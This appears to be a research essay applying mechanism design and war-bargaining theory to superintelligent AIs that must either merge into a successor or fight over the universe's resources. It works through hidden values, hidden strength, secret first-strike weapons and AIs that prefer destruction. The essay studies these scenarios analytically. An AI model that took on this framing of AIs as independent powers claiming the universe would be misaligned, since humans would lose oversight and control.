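In an example from Dai, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes the item it wants, and otherwise gets nothing. They cannot both succeed, and if they split the universe equally, both fail.

Transfers of resources do not work for these AIs. An AI with half of the universe gains nothing from another 5 per cent, while another 10 per cent gives it everything it wants and anything more is worthless to it. AGV makes an AI care about its rival by giving it a transfer equal to the rival's expected gain, but a transfer that the AI cannot use gives it no reason to care.

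Giving the successor the sum of the two goals fails here too, because it would pursue only the goal with the better chance of success. Both AIs might accept a lottery that gives each a chance of nearly 50 per cent. But as Dai pointed out, an agent that follows standard decision theory never prefers a lottery between two outcomes to the better of the two, so the successor would have no reason to hold one. The AIs would have to hold the lottery before giving the successor its goal, or build a successor that departs from standard decision theory.

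Non-linear payoffs can also help. In Garratt and Pycia's lottery, the winner gets both the object and all the money. Even if s and b are equal, so that moving the object alone creates no value, the lottery produces a gain because the money always goes to whoever has the object, and is worth more to them. Similarly, extra energy might be worth more to an AI that has chip factories. Such a gain can be enough to persuade every type to join.

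In Garratt and Pycia's general model, how the parties can reach an efficient deal depends on how much money the seller starts with. If the seller has a lot, leaving everything as it is may already be efficient. If the seller has little, a sale on fixed terms may be efficient. In between, the parties need a lottery whose odds and prizes depend on what they report. No party has to pay more than it has. In some cases, such as the lottery for everything, the parties will also report their wealth truthfully. Each does better by reporting more money, so none will understate its wealth, and a large enough penalty for failing to deliver the reported amount deters overstating it.

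If payoffs depend strongly on private information, Garratt and Pycia's general theorem applies only when each party's type lies within a narrow range. The theorem covers fewer cases as payoffs get closer to being linear in money. A later version of their work adds that efficient trade is also possible when aversion to risk, or the effect of wealth on what a party will pay, is strong enough. The general theorem also assumes that each extra unit of money is worth a little less than the one before, so it does not apply to Dai's AIs with their threshold of 60 per cent.

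Some mergers may come close to what the theorem requires. Garratt and Pycia suggest that their approach extends to two parties choosing between two options, when each prefers a different option and values money more if it gets the one it prefers. Two AIs might face such a choice if their successor could pursue only one of two projects. They might then reach an efficient deal even though each could refuse.

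### What each AI believes about the other

A's credit is an average over the values B might have, and the mechanism has to calculate it with the probabilities that A itself assigns to those values. A mistake here can be serious. Suppose that the mechanism treats all values of b between 0 and 1 as equally likely, but A thinks high values are more likely and puts the probability that b is below any number x at x². If A reports r, it expects to keep the resource with probability r². Leaving out the payment to B, which A cannot influence, A expects

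s·r² + (1 − r²)/2 = 1/2 + (s − 1/2)·r².

If s is above 1/2, this grows with r, so A reports 1. If s is below 1/2, A reports 0. An A that values the resource at 0.6 would therefore keep it from a B that values it at 0.9. If the credit were based on A's actual beliefs, it would be 2(1 − r³)/3, and A would again do best by reporting honestly.

The two AIs can hold different beliefs, but the mechanism has to use each one's actual beliefs. Asking for them is not enough, because A's credit is larger if A expects B's value to be high, which gives A a reason to exaggerate. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet avoided the problem by assuming that a party's beliefs do not depend on its type and that everyone knows those beliefs, an assumption they described as very restrictive. They also suggested that the parties might use preliminary evidence to agree on a range of plausible beliefs and reject any claim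 outside it.

Hellwig calls it "highly implausible" that a mechanism's designer would know the participants' beliefs. He also proved that when more than two parties decide on a public good, no mechanism that treats them alike can be efficient, balance the budget and keep honesty each party's best strategy across a broad class of possible beliefs. Two superintelligences might do better than a human designer if each could work out what the other should conclude from the evidence they share. Beliefs based on secret evidence would be harder to establish, and an AI might not want to reveal that evidence before it had a deal.

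The assumption of independence may also be false, for instance if the AIs learned from similar data. *Bayesian incentive compatible beliefs* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1982) uses a condition on beliefs that guarantees an efficient, balanced mechanism in which honesty is optimal, or as close to optimal as desired, whatever the payoffs are. This offers less reassurance to two parties than to larger groups, because two parties with a common prior satisfy the condition only if their types are independent. Some pairs with correlated types have a suitable mechanism even though they don't meet the condition. In one example, each party has two possible types, and each type makes the other party's matching type more likely. Because of this symmetry, an efficient, balanced and incentive-compatible mechanism exists for any payoffs.

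A third AI could restore the guarantee, because d'Aspremont and colleagues showed that only one party's type needs to be unrelated to the types of the others. The transfers needed to keep everyone honest may leave a deficit or surplus that varies with the reports. The unrelated party absorbs the difference between the actual amount and the amount it expected, and the other parties share the expected amount. On average the third AI neither gains nor loses from this, so it needs little reason to do it. For the same reason, its contribution cannot also serve as the subsidy that would persuade every type of A to join.

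## Working out how destructive war must be

Under any efficient, balanced and incentive-compatible mechanism, some type of A or B does worse than under coexistence. But if refusal leads to war, a reluctant type must compare the merger with how it expects to do in that war. Segal and Whinston's work on property rights includes a test that covers both cases. We can apply it to the running example to work out how much a war between AIs would have to destroy before every type preferred to merge.

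### A test for any disagreement payoff

Let V be the total value of the efficient decision, given everyone's true type, and let N be the number of parties. For each type of party i, work out the total value that the type expects and subtract what it expects from refusing. The type with the smallest difference is the critical type, and Kᵢ is that difference. An efficient, incentive-compatible and balanced mechanism that every type will join exists if

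the sum of all the Kᵢ ≥ (N − 1) × E[V].

In the running example, V is the larger of s and b, which averages 2/3. An A of type s expects a total of (1 + s²)/2, made up of s² from the cases where it keeps the resource and (1 − s²)/2 from the cases where B gets it. Under coexistence, A gets s by refusing, so the difference is (1 − s)²/2, which has a minimum of 0 at s = 1. B gets nothing by refusing, so its difference is (1 + b²)/2, which has a minimum of 1/2 at b = 0. These minimums are the two Kᵢ. They add up to 1/2, but the test requires 2/3, so the gap is 1/6, the same as before.

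The test comes from considering a hypothetical organiser who pays each party the value that all the others get from the decision. Each party's own value and its payment then add up to V, so honesty is its best strategy, as under AGV. The organiser also charges each party a fixed fee for joining. A type accepts the fee if V minus the fee is at least what it expects from refusing, so Kᵢ is the highest fee that every type of party i will accept.

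The organiser's payments count each party's value once for every other party, so they total (N − 1) × V. If the fees cover this on average, the parties need no outside money on average, but they still need transfers that sum to zero every time. AGV provides these. *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) explains that a suitable version of AGV turns a deficit that varies with the reports into a constant equal to its average. If that constant is zero or less, the parties can share any surplus as lump sums.

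The test is also necessary if each party's possible types form a connected range and its payoff from every decision changes smoothly with its type, at a bounded rate. Honesty and efficiency then determine each party's expected payoff up to a constant, as they determined G and H, so no other mechanism can collect more. When there are gaps between types, a deal can exist even if the test fails. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the test fails because the Kᵢ add up to 2.5 and E[V] is 3, but a price of 2 is efficient.

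Both directions of the test assume that types are independent and payoffs are linear in the currency. The test also takes the payoffs after a refusal as given, although a refusal may reveal information. *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (Cramton and Palfrey, 1990) considers parties that draw inferences from a refusal and act on them, so a party's payoff from refusing depends on what the others conclude.

### A flat loss from refusing

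Suppose that refusing leaves each AI worse off than coexistence by a fixed amount, whatever its type. If A's disagreement payoff falls by 0.1 for every type, its gain from joining rather than refusing rises by 0.1, and so does A's Kᵢ. Losses therefore reduce the shortfall one for one. In the example, the shortfall disappears when total losses reach 1/6, a third of the resource's average value under coexistence.

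The test gives the same result whichever AI bears the loss. If A alone would lose 1/6, B can pay it a lump sum of 1/6 under AGV. An A that values the resource at 1 then expects 5/6 whether it joins or refuses, and a B that values it at 0 expects nothing either way. If B alone would lose 1/6, it has to pay the full 1/3 needed for A's critical type to join. B's critical type then expects −1/6, the same as if it refused.

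The threat has to be large enough to make the most reluctant type accept, though a smaller one would be enough for most types. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) defines the degree of coercion as the amount by which a party's payoff from insisting on its rights exceeds its payoff from the mechanism. With a lump sum of 1/6, the mechanism coerces only types of A that value the resource above 0.42. The degree of coercion averages 0.064 over all types of A but reaches 1/6 when A values the resource at 1.

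Neeman studied a factory that pollutes a town, where each resident privately knows how much the pollution harms them. If the factory's profitability is public and the law sets its right to pollute at the appropriate level, the total coercion needed for an efficient outcome shrinks exponentially as the number of residents grows. Two AIs are too few to benefit from this result, and they have no legislator to set their rights. Neeman also observed that efficiency is much easier to achieve when the parties have no property rights and an arbitrator settles their disputes. Mutual destruction is similar because refusing gets each AI nothing, but the AIs would still need someone to run the mechanism.

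The 1/6 figure depends on AGV, under which an AI that could predict its rival's report would have a reason to lie. Le and colleagues required honesty to be best whatever the other party reports. The average deficit is still 1/6, but the deficit now has to vary with the reports. Under the rule described earlier, where B pays s and A receives b, it can be as large as 1. Le and colleagues found a mechanism whose deficit never exceeds 1/4, and proved that no other mechanism of this kind has a lower maximum.

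With flat losses of 1/4, the AIs would therefore not need outside money, even if each could predict the other's report. But the mechanism would then collect an average surplus of at least 1/12, which the AIs could not share without giving themselves a reason to lie. If they destroyed the surplus, the merger would be worth 2/3 − 1/12, or about 0.583. A fixed price of 1/2 would be worth 0.625, and each AI would still do best by being honest, whatever the other did. Unless a third party can use the surplus, AIs that can predict each other might do better with the fixed price, even though it misses a few transfers.

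### War with known odds

Different types would probably lose different amounts in a war, because an AI that values the resource more loses more when part of it is destroyed. Suppose both AIs know that A would win with probability p and that a share d of the resource would survive. The winner takes what survives, the loser gets nothing, and any refusal leads to war. An A of type s then expects dps from refusing, and a B of type b expects d(1 − p)b.

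For A, the difference between the total value and its disagreement payoff is

(1 + s²)/2 − dps,

which is smallest at s = dp. At that point it equals (1 − d²p²)/2. The same calculation for B gives (1 − d²(1 − p)²)/2. The test requires these to add up to at least 2/3, which simplifies to

d²(p² + (1 − p)²) ≤ 2/3.

If war destroys everything, d is 0 and the Kᵢ add up to 1, which is 1/3 more than the test requires. Both critical types value the resource at 0, and AGV gives each of them 1/6, while war would give them nothing. Either A or B could therefore pay the other a lump sum of up to 1/6, and every type would still join.

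If war destroys nothing, d is 1 and the test passes when p is between about 0.21 and 0.79. So war doesn't have to be destructive to make an efficient merger possible. When refusing means war, neither AI has a secure claim to the resource, so neither can hold out for a high price as its owner.

If A is certain to win, p is 1 and d can be at most √(2/3), or about 0.82, so war has to destroy at least about 18 per cent of the resource. At that threshold the average A would lose only about 0.09 by fighting, compared with the 1/6 required when the loss is flat. The smaller average loss is enough because the types of A that value the resource most lose the most when a share of it is destroyed, and those types were the hardest to persuade.

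The next table shows how much war has to destroy for different odds. The last column applies if the AIs use AGV without a lump sum.

| Stronger AI's chance of winning | Destruction needed with the best lump sum | Destruction needed without a lump sum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | none |
| 60% | none | 4% |
| 70% | none | 18% |
| 80% | 1% | 28% |
| 90% | 10% | 36% |
| 100% | 18% | 42% |

If fighting also uses up currency, that cost counts as a flat loss. A total cost of c adds 2c to the right side of the inequality, however the two AIs share it. For instance, if A is certain to win and war destroys only 10 per cent of the resource, fighting costs of about 0.07 are enough to satisfy the inequality. All these thresholds assume that neither AI has hidden strength.

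### Odds of winning as shares in a partnership

The limits of 0.21 and 0.79 match a result about business partners. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) studied how one partner can buy out the rest when each owns a share of an asset and privately knows what the whole asset is worth to them. With two partners whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an efficient voluntary buyout is possible if neither owns more than about 79 per cent. That condition holds for about 58 per cent of possible divisions.

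A chance p of winning a harmless war and a share p of the resource are both worth ps to A. A destructive war is like a partnership in which part of the asset has no owner. A's share is dp, B's is d(1 − p), and nobody owns the remaining 1 − d. Unowned shares make a buyout easier because no partner demands compensation for them.

The partnership also helps explain why the critical type is dp. In an efficient merger, an A of type s gets the resource with probability s. If s equals dp, A expects the same share of the resource from merging as from fighting, so on average it is neither a buyer nor a seller. Cramton and colleagues explain that the others do not have to pay such a partner to be honest, so it gains least from the mechanism.

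They also designed a bidding game that dissolves any partnership for which an efficient voluntary buyout is possible. With two AIs, each submits a sealed bid and pays it to the other whether it wins or loses. The higher bidder gets the resource. In equilibrium, an AI that values the resource at v bids v²/2, so the payments are the same as in AGV.

Before the bidding, the weaker AI pays the stronger one a lump sum. In the war example, this is d²(2p − 1)/4 if A is stronger. If A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that destroys nothing, B pays 0.1. A's critical type, which values the resource at 0.7, then expects 0.51 from the merger and 0.49 from war. B's critical type, which values it at 0.3, expects 0.11 from the merger and 0.09 from war. Without the lump sum, every type would accept the merger only if neither AI had more than about a 58 per cent chance of winning such a war.

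Cramton and colleagues began with a proposal by the US Federal Communications Commission to allocate mobile-phone licences by lottery. Before the draw, each of n applicants has a 1/n chance of winning and in effect owns that share of the licence. They argued that the applicants should form a cartel and use the bidding game to choose which of them gets the licence, because this is more efficient than holding the lottery, even if the winner may resell. A fully efficient resale is impossible once one applicant owns the whole licence. Two AIs are in a similar position before a war, because uncertainty about who would win helps them to merge, and a victory for either side would remove it.

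Even odds work so well in the example partly because the AIs are equally likely to value the resource more. In *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*, Segal and Whinston (2011) proved more generally that every type is willing to join if refusal leads to a lottery that gives each possible allocation the same probability as the mechanism does. A harmless war satisfies this condition if each AI's chance of winning equals its chance of valuing the resource more.

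Suppose that B's value can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, while A's still lies between 0 and 1. A then has the higher value only a quarter of the time, so a harmless war that A wins a quarter of the time passes the general test. So does a harmless war that A wins anywhere from about 10 to 58 per cent of the time. But a harmless war that A has a 70 per cent chance of winning now fails, because it favours the AI that probably values the resource less. To pass the test, war must destroy a third of the resource if A is certain to win, but only about 9 per cent if B is.

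Instead of fighting after a refusal, the AIs might divide the resource peacefully, with each getting the average share that an efficient merger would give it. Segal and Whinston proved that this also permits an efficient deal if total value is convex in the decision, which rules out diminishing returns. *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (2002) shows that diminishing returns can prevent an efficient deal. When two parties with such preferences and private values bargain over something divisible, even the best mechanism leaves the outcome closer to the starting allocation than efficiency requires.

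Intermediate rights can also be hard to set at an efficient level. In one of Neeman's examples, with a factory and 15 residents, voluntary bargaining is efficient if the factory has a right to produce between 53.1 and 53.8 per cent of its maximum output. When Neeman made returns diminish slightly faster, no level of that right made bargaining efficient. Nobody sets the odds of a war between AIs to make bargaining efficient, so the wide range in the running example may be unusually favourable.

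### Total destruction with more than two AIs

Now let there be n AIs whose values are all equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose that a refusal by any of them starts a war among all of them. If AI i wins with probability pᵢ, the test becomes

the sum of all the (dpᵢ)^(n/(n − 1)) ≤ n/(n + 1).

With d = 1, the test is the condition that Cramton and colleagues found for partnerships. With d = 0, which means total destruction, the left side is zero, so the test is met for any number of AIs. The Kᵢ exceed what the test requires by (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 1/3 for two AIs, 1/2 for three and about 0.82 for ten.

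The result does not depend on the uniform distribution. Take three AIs that value the resource at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If the successor ignored the first AI's goals but kept the resource, the resource would be worth 0.6. If it ignored either of the others, the resource would be worth 0.9. The three amounts add up to 2.4, and the test requires twice 0.9, or 1.8. The difference, 0.6, equals the second-highest value, as it would for any list of values. Since every combination of values passes the test, the average passes too, whatever the distribution. Figueroa and Skreta call this kind of result strong possibility.

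The surplus equals what an auction would raise if the winner paid the second-highest bid. The AIs could hold such an auction and share the expected proceeds, using AGV to balance the transfers. With an equal split, the least eager type, which gains least, would get 1/6 if there were two or three AIs but only about 0.08 if there were ten. Every type would still do better than in a war that destroyed everything.

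The more AIs there are, the less war has to destroy for all of them to accept a merger. If one AI is certain to win, war has to destroy about 18 per cent of the resource with two AIs, 17 per cent with three and 8 per cent with ten. If war destroys nothing, the share of possible odds of winning at which all the AIs would accept a merger rises from 58 per cent with two AIs to 93 per cent with four and 99 per cent with six, according to Cramton and colleagues' figures for partnerships. However, these numbers are for the case where one refusal brings war to everyone. If the remaining AIs could merge without the one that refused, its payoff from refusing would depend on how they treated it.

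The argument with three AIs extends to many other decisions. Suppose refusal is worth zero to every AI and no AI ever values the chosen outcome below zero. Total destruction then passes whenever the successor could serve the remaining AIs at least as well if it dropped one AI's goals but kept that AI's resources. This covers any division of assets in which having more never hurts, including the case where each AI owns one of two substitute assets, which Figueroa and Skreta found impossible under coexistence.

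The condition can fail when the AIs have to share the cost of a project. Segal and Whinston proved that efficient voluntary bargaining is impossible for a class of public goods, even if a party that refuses pays nothing and gets no benefit from the good. In a simple version, a project costs 1 unit of currency, and two AIs each value it at between 0 and 1. They should carry it out only if their values total more than 1. If one AI values the project at 0, the total cannot exceed 1, because the other AI's value is at most 1. Both Kᵢ are therefore 0, while the expected gain from the efficient decision is 1/6, so the test fails by 1/6.

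In the project example, an AI that refuses still has the currency it would have spent. If war also took 1/12 of a unit from each AI, the test would pass. A disagreement payoff therefore has to include everything an AI could lose. In the main example, the payoff of 0 for mutual destruction covers only the disputed resource. If war also destroyed the AIs' energy or computing power, refusal would be worse and the test would pass by a wider margin.

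### Weak rights without war

A liability rule can weaken an owner's position without destroying anything. It lets one party take another's property by paying a set price. In the running example, B might have the right to take the resource from A for 1/2. If the AIs could not bargain, B would take it whenever its value b was above 1/2, and the resource would be worth 5/8 on average to its holder. The subsidy needed for an efficient deal would fall from 1/6 to 1/24.

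Segal and Whinston proved that no price for such an option eliminates the shortfall. The price that minimises it is the average value of the resource to the party that might lose it. They also found that slightly weakening an ownership right can make the average result worse. Without a subsidy, and under the best balanced mechanism, a price close to either end of the range of values gives a worse average result than a price exactly at that end. So the threat of seizure does not always help AIs bargain, even when it makes the owner less secure.

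Other work on weak rights is more optimistic but makes different assumptions. In an example from *Exchange Efficiency with Weak Ownership Rights* (Bar-Gill and Persico, 2016), an asset is worth 10 to its owner in each of two periods. A rival who values it at 8 a period arrives in the first period, and another who values it at 7 arrives in the second. Each rival may seize the asset for a payment of 3, and each has all the bargaining power.

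In the second period, the new rival would gain 7 − 3 = 4 by seizing the asset, but the owner will pay it 7 to leave. In the first period, the rival would gain 5 from seizing and using the asset and could expect another 3 in the next period, or 8 in total, but the owner will pay it 10 to leave. The asset stays with the owner, who values it most but keeps only 3 of the 20 units it produces.

Bar-Gill and Persico proved that outcomes like this are possible however weak the owner's rights are, as long as parties who value the property more are not much worse compensated, much weaker in bargaining or much easier to rob. This resembles the finding that a merger between unequal AIs is harder when war favours the one that needs the resource less.

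In Bar-Gill and Persico's model, however, the parties know each other's values, so the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified does not arise. They leave open how weak and strong rights would compare if values were private. They also assume a strong state that enforces both the payments for seizure and the agreements not to seize. Without enforcement, a rival could take the owner's payment and then threaten the owner again. Bar-Gill and Persico suggest that the owner would then pay less each time, because a rival that seized the asset could expect to lose it too, but they did not fully analyse that case.

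## Checking the types that would still choose war

If even one type expects more from war than from merging, nobody can guarantee that every type will join. In the calculations so far, such a type was unlikely because both AIs knew the odds of victory and how much a war would destroy. Real rivals might hide information about both. An AI could have a weapon its rival has never seen, or backups that would survive an attack, and would then fear war less than its rival supposes.

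### Hidden costs

Fey and Ramsay's fixed division gives each side a share equal to its chance of victory. It keeps the peace even if the AIs hide their costs of fighting or how much they value the resource. If A values the resource at s, wins with probability p and loses c by fighting, it expects ps − c from war and ps from its share. Whether A accepts a given share depends only on p and the ratio c/s, so Fey and Ramsay treat an unknown value as another form of unknown cost.

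Under this division, an AI gains nothing from being willing to fight. An AI that war would harm little can do better than one it would harm a lot only if the bargaining carries some risk of war. An AI that war would harm unusually little may therefore prefer a riskier bargaining procedure, even though it would accept the fixed division if the only alternative were war.

### Hidden strength

Now suppose that each AI knows its own strength but not its rival's. In Fey and Ramsay's model of this case, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 to whichever gets it. Their strengths, t₁ and t₂, are independent. A's chance of winning a war rises with t₁ and falls with t₂. War reduces A's payoff by c₁ and B's by c₂, and both AIs know these amounts. Either can start a war if it dislikes the terms.

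Let w₁ be the chance of victory that the strongest type of A expects, averaged over all the strengths B might have, and let w₂ be the same for the strongest type of B. An arrangement that never leads to war exists exactly when

c₁ + c₂ ≥ w₁ + w₂ − 1.

The right side measures how far the two strongest types disagree about A's chance of winning. The strongest A puts that chance at w₁ and the strongest B puts it at 1 − w₂, so their estimates differ by w₁ + w₂ − 1.

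To see why lower costs make some risk of war unavoidable, suppose an arrangement always keeps the peace. An AI's strength then affects its payoff only through what it says and does while bargaining. A weak A can say and do whatever a strong A would and get the same share, so every type of A must expect the same share, S, and every type of B must expect 1 − S. The strongest A expects w₁ − c₁ from war, so S must be at least that large. The strongest B expects w₂ − c₂, so 1 − S must be at least that large. Adding the two conditions gives 1 ≥ w₁ + w₂ − c₁ − c₂, which is the threshold.

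The arrangement still fails if A learns something about B's strength from the terms on offer and revises its estimate of its chances of winning. A's revised estimates, averaged over all the terms it might see, must equal its original estimate, so the strongest A still needs w₁ − c₁ on average.

Conversely, if the costs reach the threshold, a fixed division prevents war. A gets the share w₁ − c₁, or nothing if that is negative, whatever either AI reports. No type of A expects more from war, because weaker types have worse chances than the strongest. B gets the rest, which is at least w₂ − c₂, the most any type of B expects from war. The terms are the same for every type, so neither AI learns anything from them that would make it reconsider.

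For example, suppose A's strength t₁ and B's strength t₂ are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and A wins with probability 1/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2. Averaged over B's possible strengths, A's chance of winning is 1/4 + t₁/2. The strongest A therefore expects to win with probability 3/4, and so does the strongest B, although the odds would be even if these two types met. A division can satisfy both only if their combined losses from war are at least 3/4 + 3/4 − 1 = 1/2 of the prize. If each AI would lose 0.25 of the prize by fighting, the strongest types expect 0.5 from war, so an even split is just enough for them. If each would lose only 0.1, both strongest types expect 0.65, and no division can give them both that much.

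Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, derived the corresponding threshold for a war that destroys a known share of the prize. Peace is possible in every case if the share that survives is at most 1/(w₁ + w₂). That limit is 2/3 in the example, so war has to destroy at least a third of the prize. If war destroys more than half, an even split always works, because even an AI certain to win would get less than half by fighting.

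Peace is harder to guarantee when both AIs are probably weak, because a strong AI is then more confident of facing a weak rival. In the example, if both AIs have the same average strength, the costs of war must total 1 minus that average. With an average of 0.9, the strongest type expects to win only 55 per cent of the time, and costs of 0.1 are enough. With an average of 0.1, it expects to win 95 per cent of the time, and the costs must reach 0.9. Bester and Wärneryd also found that if extra strength brings diminishing returns, greater uncertainty about a rival's strength raises the costs needed to guarantee peace.

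Even when a peaceful arrangement exists, the way the AIs bargain can still lead to war. Suppose that only B knows A's true chance of victory, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. By Fey and Ramsay's threshold, a peaceful arrangement exists if the two sides' costs of war total at least 0.2. But if A makes B a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the costs must total at least 0.4 before A will offer terms that every type of B accepts. If the costs are lower, A does better by demanding more and risking war with the strongest types of B.

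### Gains from merging and losses that count

Fey and Ramsay's threshold leaves out the value that an efficient merger adds, some of which could go to reluctant types. To include it, return to the running example and add private strengths that are independent of the private values. A peaceful merger gives every strength of a given AI the same expected payoff, for the reason in the proof above. The test for participation therefore has to use the strongest type's chance of victory for each AI. If a share d of the resource survives a war, the test becomes

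d²(w₁² + w₂²) ≤ 2/3.

If w₁ and w₂ are both 3/4, d can be at most about 0.77, so every type will join an efficient merger only if war would destroy at least about 23 per cent of the resource. If the AIs simply split the resource in half, war would have to destroy at least a third. When both AIs knew that the odds were even, they would join even if war destroyed nothing.

The calculation also depends on whose losses count. In *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, Liu (2021) allowed leaders to bear a larger or smaller share of the losses from war than their citizens. Peace is possible in Liu's model if the prize is large enough to give both sides what they would expect from war at their strongest, with leaders' and citizens' expectations weighted by their influence. A superintelligence might also have parts with different interests. If each AI would lose 0.25 in a war, but the part that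 decides whether to fight would bear only half of that, the losses that count would total 0.25, less than the 0.5 required in the example.

Countries sometimes try to prove their resolve by exposing their leaders to penalties for backing down. Liu found that such penalties cannot make a peaceful arrangement possible if it wasn't already. If there is never a war, leaders of every type choose whatever message brings the best settlement, so no one can infer their strength from their messages.

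### How often the AIs would fight

If the threshold isn't met, some pair of types will fight, but we can't infer how often. Fey and Ramsay proved that if extra strength always improves the odds of winning, the weakest types never fight, stronger ones sometimes do, and the strongest always do, although any of these groups may be empty.

Suppose each AI would lose 0.1 in a war and both must accept an even split at the same time. If A has strength t₁, it expects 1/4 + t₁/2 − 0.1 from war, which exceeds 0.5 when t₁ is above 0.7. This suggests that 30 per cent of each AI's types would refuse.

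The actual number is higher. A's answer matters only if B accepts, because if B refuses, war follows anyway. Only the weaker types of B accept, so A should compare the split with a war against those types. In equilibrium, each AI accepts only if its strength is below 0.4. If A's strength is 0.4, the rivals that accept have an average strength of 0.2, and A would beat them 60 per cent of the time. After costs, A would expect 0.5 from war, the same as the split offers. Both AIs are below 0.4 in only 16 per cent of cases, so they fight in the other 84 per cent.

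If C is the total cost of war, the chance of peace under this procedure is 4C², up to the threshold of C = 1/2. At C = 0.4 it is 64 per cent, and at C = 0.49 it is 96 per cent. War is therefore rare in this example when C is just below the threshold. Another procedure might make peace more likely at low costs, but none could remove the risk of war altogether.

### A hidden first strike

Costs equal to the whole prize always meet Fey and Ramsay's threshold, because w₁ + w₂ − 1 cannot exceed 1. They considered such costs unlikely in most conflicts between countries, but mutual destruction would reach that level. If both AIs knew for certain that any war would destroy everything, hidden strength would not matter.

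However, the proof requires the costs to be common knowledge, meaning that each AI knows them, knows that its rival knows them, and so on. This condition can fail if either AI has even one secret weapon.

Suppose that each AI has an independent 1 per cent chance of possessing a hidden first-strike weapon. If only one AI has the weapon, it wins the whole prize in a war without loss. If both have it, or neither does, war destroys everything. An AI with the weapon therefore expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 of the prize from war, and any peaceful arrangement would have to give it at least that much. The same is true of its rival, and no division of the prize gives both AIs 0.99.

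An AI cannot get better terms just by announcing that it has the weapon, because an AI without it would make the same announcement. So if there is never a war, every type must again expect the same share.

Yet an even split avoids war in most cases. An AI without the weapon expects to gain nothing by fighting, so it accepts. War happens only if at least one AI has the weapon, and the chance that neither does is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. Both AIs have it in only one case in 10,000, so the usual war in this example is a quick victory for one side rather than mutual destruction.

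The guarantee is no easier to provide when the weapon is rarer. The next table shows what happens under an even split for different chances that an AI has the weapon.

| Chance of having the weapon | Expected payoff from war with the weapon | Chance of peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 98% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 81% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 100%, if each AI expects the other to accept |

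If the weapon is very rare, war is unlikely, but an AI that has the weapon is almost certain it would win. If each AI has a 50 per cent chance of having the weapon, one that has it fears that its rival does too, and an even split can satisfy every type.

A more complicated arrangement could reduce the risk further by testing claims to have the weapon. Suppose that an AI gets the whole prize half the time and has to fight the other half if it alone makes the claim, and that the two always fight if both make it. An AI with the weapon still expects 0.99 of the prize. An AI without it expects 0.495 whether it lies or tells the truth, so it gains nothing by lying. If each AI has a 1 per cent chance of having the weapon, this would cut the chance of war from about 2 per cent to 1 per cent. But the arrangement cannot remove the risk, because it works only if a false claim can lead to war.

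Greater destruction makes a merger more likely only if it also affects the AI with the weapon. That AI would accept an even split if its own first strike destroyed about half of the prize. The damage from a war between two AIs that lack the weapon doesn't affect its decision.

### AIs that prefer destruction

In the earlier calculations, mutual destruction was worth zero to both AIs, and no AI valued a merged outcome below zero. But an AI that cares about stopping its rival from achieving its goals might value a merger below zero. For instance, if A wants to minimise suffering and B wants to create something that A believes would suffer, A might prefer an empty universe to one where their successor serves both goals.

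Suppose that the resource is worth 1 to A if it serves A's goals and −h₁ if it serves B's. If the successor devotes a share x to A's goals, the result is worth x − h₁(1 − x) to A. A prefers this to total destruction only if

x ≥ h₁/(1 + h₁).

If A dislikes B's use of the resource twice as much as it likes its own, h₁ is 2 and A needs at least two thirds of the resource. B's minimum share depends in the same way on its own dislike, h₂. Some division satisfies both AIs if and only if h₁ × h₂ is at most 1. With h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.2, the successor could devote 70 per cent of the resource to A's goals and 30 per cent to B's. With h₁ = h₂ = 2, at least one AI prefers destruction under every division. If the AIs hide how much they dislike each other's goals, a fixed division has to satisfy the most hostile type of each.

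Such AIs still don't have to fight. If both would rather see the resource destroyed than shared, they could agree to destroy it, or to build a successor that never uses it, and keep everything else they would lose in a war. The successor could instead look for uses of the resource that neither AI objects to. A bargain fails only if an AI values the fight itself, or if war would ruin something its rival wants that no agreement would ruin. A threat of mutual destruction can't deter an AI that values its rival's losses more than it minds its own.

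### AIs that gamble on victory

A different kind of AI might fight because it likes the gamble. Suppose each AI values a share x of the resource at x², so having all of it is four times as good as having half. An even split is then worth 0.25 to each AI, while an even chance of getting everything in a war that destroys nothing is worth 0.5. War would have to destroy about 29 per cent of the resource for an even split to be as good.

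Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, assumed that states do not have such preferences. He compared a leader who has them to a compulsive gambler, who accepts one bet after another until the state is gone, and doubted that many leaders had been like this. His doubt is weak evidence about AIs, whose goals need not resemble those of people who rose to lead a state. An AI with Dai's threshold goal needs at least 60 per cent of the universe, so an even split is worth nothing to it. If that split were the only alternative to war, the AI would fight for even a 1 per cent chance of victory.

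A lottery deals with both kinds of gambler. If A would win a war half the time, the AIs can instead draw lots for the whole resource, which gives each the same odds without the destruction. An AI with only a 1 per cent chance of winning a war should accept any lottery that gives it better odds. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. The AIs would need to agree on the odds, though, and the loser would have to accept the result.

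### Whether rational AIs would ever fight

One view is that sufficiently rational AIs would never go to war. War wastes resources, so both sides could always do better by agreeing to the same result without fighting. If two AIs fight because they disagree about who would win, at least one of them is mistaken. Better reasoners should notice this, agree on the odds and divide the resources accordingly. If they could not agree on the odds, they could simulate the war, or fight over 1 per cent of the universe after committing to let the result settle the rest.

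Fearon's theory starts from the same puzzle. Suppose two sides are dividing $100, and each could instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than $30. These divisions form the bargaining range, which exists because fighting has a cost. The range disappears if both sides are sure of victory, because each then expects $80 from fighting.

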